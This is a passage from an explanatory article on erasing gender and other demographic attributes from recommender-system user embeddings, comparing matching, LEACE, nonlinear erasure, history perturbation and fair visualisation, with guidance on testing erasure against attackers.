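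| Embeddings | Neural network, 2023 | XGBoost, 2023 | Neural network, 2025 | XGBoost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62–0.75 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.69–0.83 | 0.65–0.79 |
| User-to-user | 0.50–0.52 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.50–0.73 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Distribution | 0.50–0.54 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.39–0.72 | 0.36–0.60 |

In 2023, XGBoost identified almost everyone's gender from the user-to-user version, far better than it had from the original embeddings. Anyone who had tested that version with the neural network alone would have concluded that the removal had worked.

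Li and colleagues found that the method had concentrated each gender's embeddings in a narrow range near the overall average. Suppose one number in the embedding is close to 0.300001 for every woman and 0.300003 for every man. A decision tree can separate the two groups by splitting at 0.300002. A neural network would need very large weights to detect such a small difference, and the researchers' network had a penalty on large weights. Rescaling the embeddings before training the network might have revealed the remaining gender information, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

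Even minimizing the user-to-user objective exactly would not hide gender. With equal numbers of women and men and a small α, doing so shrinks the gap between their averages only about twice as much as it shrinks the variation within each gender. In the 64-number example from the section on measurement, the averages would be one standard deviation apart instead of two, and the best attacker would still infer gender correctly for 69 per cent of users.

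The researchers also drew t-SNE maps of these embeddings, coloured by each attacker's predictions. Nearly every point had the same colour on the neural network's map, while XGBoost's map looked almost the same as one coloured by users' true genders. Such a map therefore shows how well one attacker predicts gender, not how much gender information the embeddings contain.

### What the reproduction found

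The 2025 results confirm that the user-to-user version fails, but they are also worse than the 2023 results for the distribution version. For one recommender on the larger film dataset, the distribution version reduced the neural network's AUC only from 0.81 to 0.72, whereas the 2023 paper reported 0.52 after erasure. Adversarial training, included for comparison, raised the network's AUC from 0.73 to 0.77 for one recommender on the smaller film dataset. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* presents its results as a reproduction and doesn't discuss these differences.

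In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that the distribution version improved recommendation quality by an average of 6 per cent on NDCG, a score that is higher when suitable items are nearer the top of the list. In 2025, NDCG for the top ten items fell in all six combinations, by between 0.2 and 4.2 per cent.

Some of the AUCs after erasure are well below 0.5, which means that the attacker was wrong more often than chance would explain. One likely reason is that the method matches women and men across all users, including those in the attacker's test set. If women in the training set score slightly higher than men on some number, women in the test set must then score slightly lower, so the attacker learns the wrong rule. An attacker who knew this could reverse its guesses, turning an AUC of 0.36 into 0.64. An AUC far below 0.5 is therefore a warning sign and does not mean that users are better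 protected.

### Attributes with more than two groups

Comparing every pair of groups becomes slow when an attribute has many values. For eight countries, there are 28 pairs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, compare each group with the whole population instead, which requires only eight comparisons:

(1/*T*) Σₜ MMD²(group *t*, all users) + α × ranking penalty

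*T* is the number of groups. The ranking penalty replaces the rule that embeddings must stay near their original values. It penalises changes in the order of each user's original top 20 items. If the item originally in third place now scores 0.30 and the one originally in fourth scores 0.32, a margin of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.32 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.07. The formula also penalises items outside the list that score too highly.

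This makes sense because small changes to an embedding can reorder a list, while larger ones can leave it unchanged. When the researchers added random noise to embeddings, the similarity of the lists to the originals correlated at −0.77 with the ranking penalty, but only −0.26 with the distance from the original embeddings.

They tested the method on four datasets, with two recommenders and two attributes for each. On the original embeddings, the neural-network attacker averaged an F1 of 0.66 and a balanced accuracy of 0.59. Erasure lowered the F1 by 27.55 per cent, to about 0.48, and the balanced accuracy by 37.6 per cent, to about 0.38. Guessing would give an average balanced accuracy of 0.37, because some attributes have seven or eight groups.

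| Attribute | Original | Adversarial training | Matching | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, films | 76.0% | 55.5% | 50.4% | 50% |
| Age group, films | 60.6% | 37.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gender, music | 69.1% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 50% |
| Country, music | 42.6% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Anonymised attribute, short videos | 82.4% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 50% |

These are balanced accuracies for one of the two recommenders, using the larger film dataset. Matching reduced NDCG by an average of 1.91 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for adversarial training. Matching was also much faster. With the other recommender, it took 92 seconds to hide country in the music data, while adversarial training took 2,617 seconds.

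Because the user-to-user version had failed, Chen and colleagues also tried nine kinds of attacker on the film data, including nearest neighbours, support vector machines and several tree-based methods. After matching, none predicted gender with a balanced accuracy above 51.5 per cent. After adversarial training, all nine scored between 54 and 56 per cent.

The short-video result is less reassuring. The dataset has almost 22,000 users, so chance can't explain a balanced accuracy of 55.9 per cent. The parity bound in the previous section implies that a decision based on these embeddings could still differ between the two groups by at least 12 percentage points.

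Hiding two attributes at once was harder. In the music data, erasing either gender or country alone had brought the attacker close to chance. When both were erased, the attacker's combined balanced accuracy, which gives more weight to attributes with more groups, fell by 36 per cent, from about 0.48 to 0.31. Chance on this measure is 0.20, so more than a third of the attacker's original advantage over guessing remained.

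Matching also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The researchers dropped users without valid attribute information. A real platform can't drop people who left their religion blank, so it would have to guess their religion before it could protect them with this method.

### Subtracting directions

Linear erasure avoids that problem. Engineers use labelled users to find a rule and can then apply the same rule to everyone.

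The simplest method subtracts one direction, such as the difference between women's and men's averages, but this can leave demographic information behind. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this problem in word embeddings. Earlier researchers had "debiased" these by removing the direction between words such as "he" and "she", so that "nurse" was no closer to one than to the other. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had been most strongly associated with either gender and divided them into two clusters using the debiased embeddings. The clusters still matched the original associations of 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing, because words such as "nurse" remained close to other stereotypically female words.

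The measure of bias had improved because it covered only the direction that the method removed. A company would make the same mistake if it subtracted a gender direction from its user embeddings and then checked that women and men had equal averages along that direction.

Iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, repeatedly removes directions from the embeddings until linear probes can no longer predict the demographic attribute. This can remove many dimensions, and Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) note in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that it doesn't protect against attackers who use non-linear models.

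LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates the answer in one step. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

*x*′ = *x* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. Read from right to left, the LEACE formula centres the embedding, rescales it so that all directions vary equally, picks out the part that lies along the direction correlated with the attribute (*P*), returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from the original embedding. For an attribute with two groups, this removes at most one direction. It makes the groups' averages equal and changes the embeddings less than any other linear rule that does so, measured by squared distance.

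If women and men differ only in their averages, as in the 64-number example, removing one dimension is enough. The best attacker's accuracy would fall from 84 to 50 per cent, and the other 63 dimensions would not change.

For the six film fans in the first section, LEACE would set the first number to zero. The second number averages zero for both genders, so a logistic regression would give everyone a 50 per cent chance of being a woman. But the women's values are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the men's are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so a decision tree with three thresholds could still predict all six people's genders correctly.

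LEACE also doesn't remove differences in how spread out the groups' numbers are. In the earlier example, where women and men differed only in this way, it would leave the embeddings unchanged, and a non-linear probe would work as well as before. *MANCE* (2026) therefore applies LEACE first, then removes directions in which the groups' spread differs, and then uses a slower method on what remains.

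LEACE guarantees equal group averages only for the users on whom engineers fit it. A linear probe trained and tested on those users will therefore score exactly at chance, but He and colleagues point out that this score provides no evidence about new users. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that an encoder that keeps training after engineers fit LEACE can move the information into directions that the old rule doesn't affect. The paper's method refits the rule every five rounds of training. A platform that updates its recommender daily would also need to refit it regularly.

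*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protecting embeddings from every kind of attacker as largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that earlier non-linear methods offer limited guarantees. Akbari and colleagues found that several of these methods still let attackers partly recover attributes. Their method, Obliviator, changes embeddings in small steps. Each step reduces a general measure of statistical dependence on the attribute while preserving information about a chosen task. They report that Obliviator withstands non-linear attackers and keeps more useful information than competing methods. It keeps more of this information when the original model separates the task from the attribute more clearly.

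### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Erasure becomes harder when the attribute is related to what the embeddings are for. Suppose that each embedding has one number for liking romances (1 or 0) and another for being a woman (1 or 0), and that 70 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men like romances. LEACE would leave a single dimension, equivalent to the first number minus 0.4 times the second:

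| | Likes romances | Doesn't like romances |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Men | 1 | 0 |

Women and men both average 0.3, so a linear probe would find no difference between them. But anyone who knows that a user likes romances could tell the user's gender from the remaining number.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a task and an attribute are associated, an embedding can't keep a linear signal for the task while hiding the attribute from linear probes both overall and among people with the same value for the task. In tests on photographs of celebrities, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, LEACE left information about the attribute being removed within the task groups for every model. The difference between the overall and within-group results grew with the strength of the association between the two attributes.

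Their medical example shows how a reasonable check can miss this. A hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, the embeddings still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor might nevertheless conclude that the embeddings added nothing, because an attacker using them did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone.

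He and colleagues propose equalising the averages within each task group instead. In the romance example, this would delete the number for gender and keep the one for taste. The method recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in detecting collapsed lungs. But taste would still predict gender with an AUC of 0.7, so a company that wants to hide gender completely would also have to remove some information about taste.

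### Changing the histories

Engineers can also alter users' histories before training. PerBlur, which Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson proposed in 2021, adds items typical of the other gender and can remove items typical of the user's own. The additions fit the user's tastes, so a woman who likes slow historical dramas might have a slow historical war film added to her history. The researchers reported that recommenders trained on the altered histories performed about as well as before, while a classifier could no longer reliably predict gender from them.

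*A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* describes a similar method by Escobedo and colleagues. The method scores how stereotypical each part of a user's history is, then adds items, removes them or reduces their weight according to that score.

These methods give every model trained on the altered data the same protection, but the data are partly false. A recommender that explains its suggestions with "because you watched" could name a film the user has never seen.

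An attacker may also be able to see the alterations. Strucks, Slokom and Larson showed in 2019 that simple plots of data altered by BlurMe, an older method, could reveal which items it had added. An attacker could then delete those items and recover something close to the original history. Testing such a method only with a classifier that doesn't account for the alterations would not reveal this weakness.

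### A clean map of unchanged embeddings

Some methods remove demographic patterns from the map but not from the embeddings. Conditional t-SNE can do this, and Peltonen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Neighbor Embedding*, designed a method called Fair-NeRV for the purpose. It positions users by minimising

β × neighbour errors + (1 − β) × fairness cost

The neighbour errors measure how badly the map preserves each person's neighbours in the full data, with less weight on errors that help to mix the groups. The fairness penalty measures how far the mix of groups around each point on the map departs from a target mix based on each group's share of the whole dataset.

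Peltonen and colleagues tested how many of a person's neighbours on the map someone would have to include before the neighbours' mix of groups no longer helped to predict that person's group. Each map showed about 500 people or communities.

| Data and attribute | t-SNE | Conditional t-SNE | Fair-NeRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| American census records, gender | 347 | 153 | 17 |
| German bank customers, under or over 25 | 361 | 210 | 28 |
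| American communities, share of Black residents | 474 | 425 | 28 |

The method therefore mixed the groups at a much finer scale than t-SNE did. It also preserved other clusters well, which makes it useful to an analyst who already knows about the gender pattern and wants to look for others.

However, like conditional t-SNE, the program only moves points on the map, so a probe of the full embeddings would be exactly as accurate as before. The program also mixed the colours using the labels of the people on the map, so a company that published such a map would show only that the program had worked, not that its embeddings don't reveal gender. The map could protect users only if the company shared the two map coordinates and kept the full embeddings private.

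### What a convincing test needs

A test of erasure should start with new attackers trained after the embeddings are final, including a linear model, a neural network with rescaled inputs and a tree-based model. The same attackers should first succeed on the original embeddings, since otherwise their failure after erasure isn't evidence that the information is gone.

The test should only include users whose data was not used to fit the erasure or train the attackers. LEACE allows this because it can process new users without their labels. Matching can't be tested in the same way because it moves each stored embedding according to that person's known group. A company that uses matching should separately test what happens to users whose group it doesn't know.

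The number of test users limits what the company can claim. The smaller film dataset has only 273 women and 670 men, so even if every user is tested once, a balanced accuracy close to 50 per cent can't rule out a parity gap of 7 points.

The attackers used in the test should also have the information a real attacker would have. If an insurer will receive embeddings along with customers' occupations, the test should measure how well the embeddings predict gender among people with the same occupation. It should also cover combinations of attributes, such as being young and female, because embeddings could hide age and gender separately but still reveal the combination.

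Finally, the company should test the recommendations. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) reports that a simple attack inferred sensitive attributes from recommendation lists with accuracy well above chance. If a system computed its lists only from embeddings that were independent of gender, the lists couldn't reveal gender. But many systems also use recent clicks, location or other data, and they often leave out items that the user has already bought or watched. If a list of popular films has no romances, the user may have already seen them, which could hint at their gender.

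Changing the embeddings can also affect the outputs in unexpected ways. When Lu and colleagues removed a gender direction from language models, the recommendations for "a woman" and "a man" became more different. Removing political information from the reconstruction of X's recommender made it less accurate. A company should therefore compare recommendation quality for each group before and after erasure, because a small average loss could mainly affect a minority.
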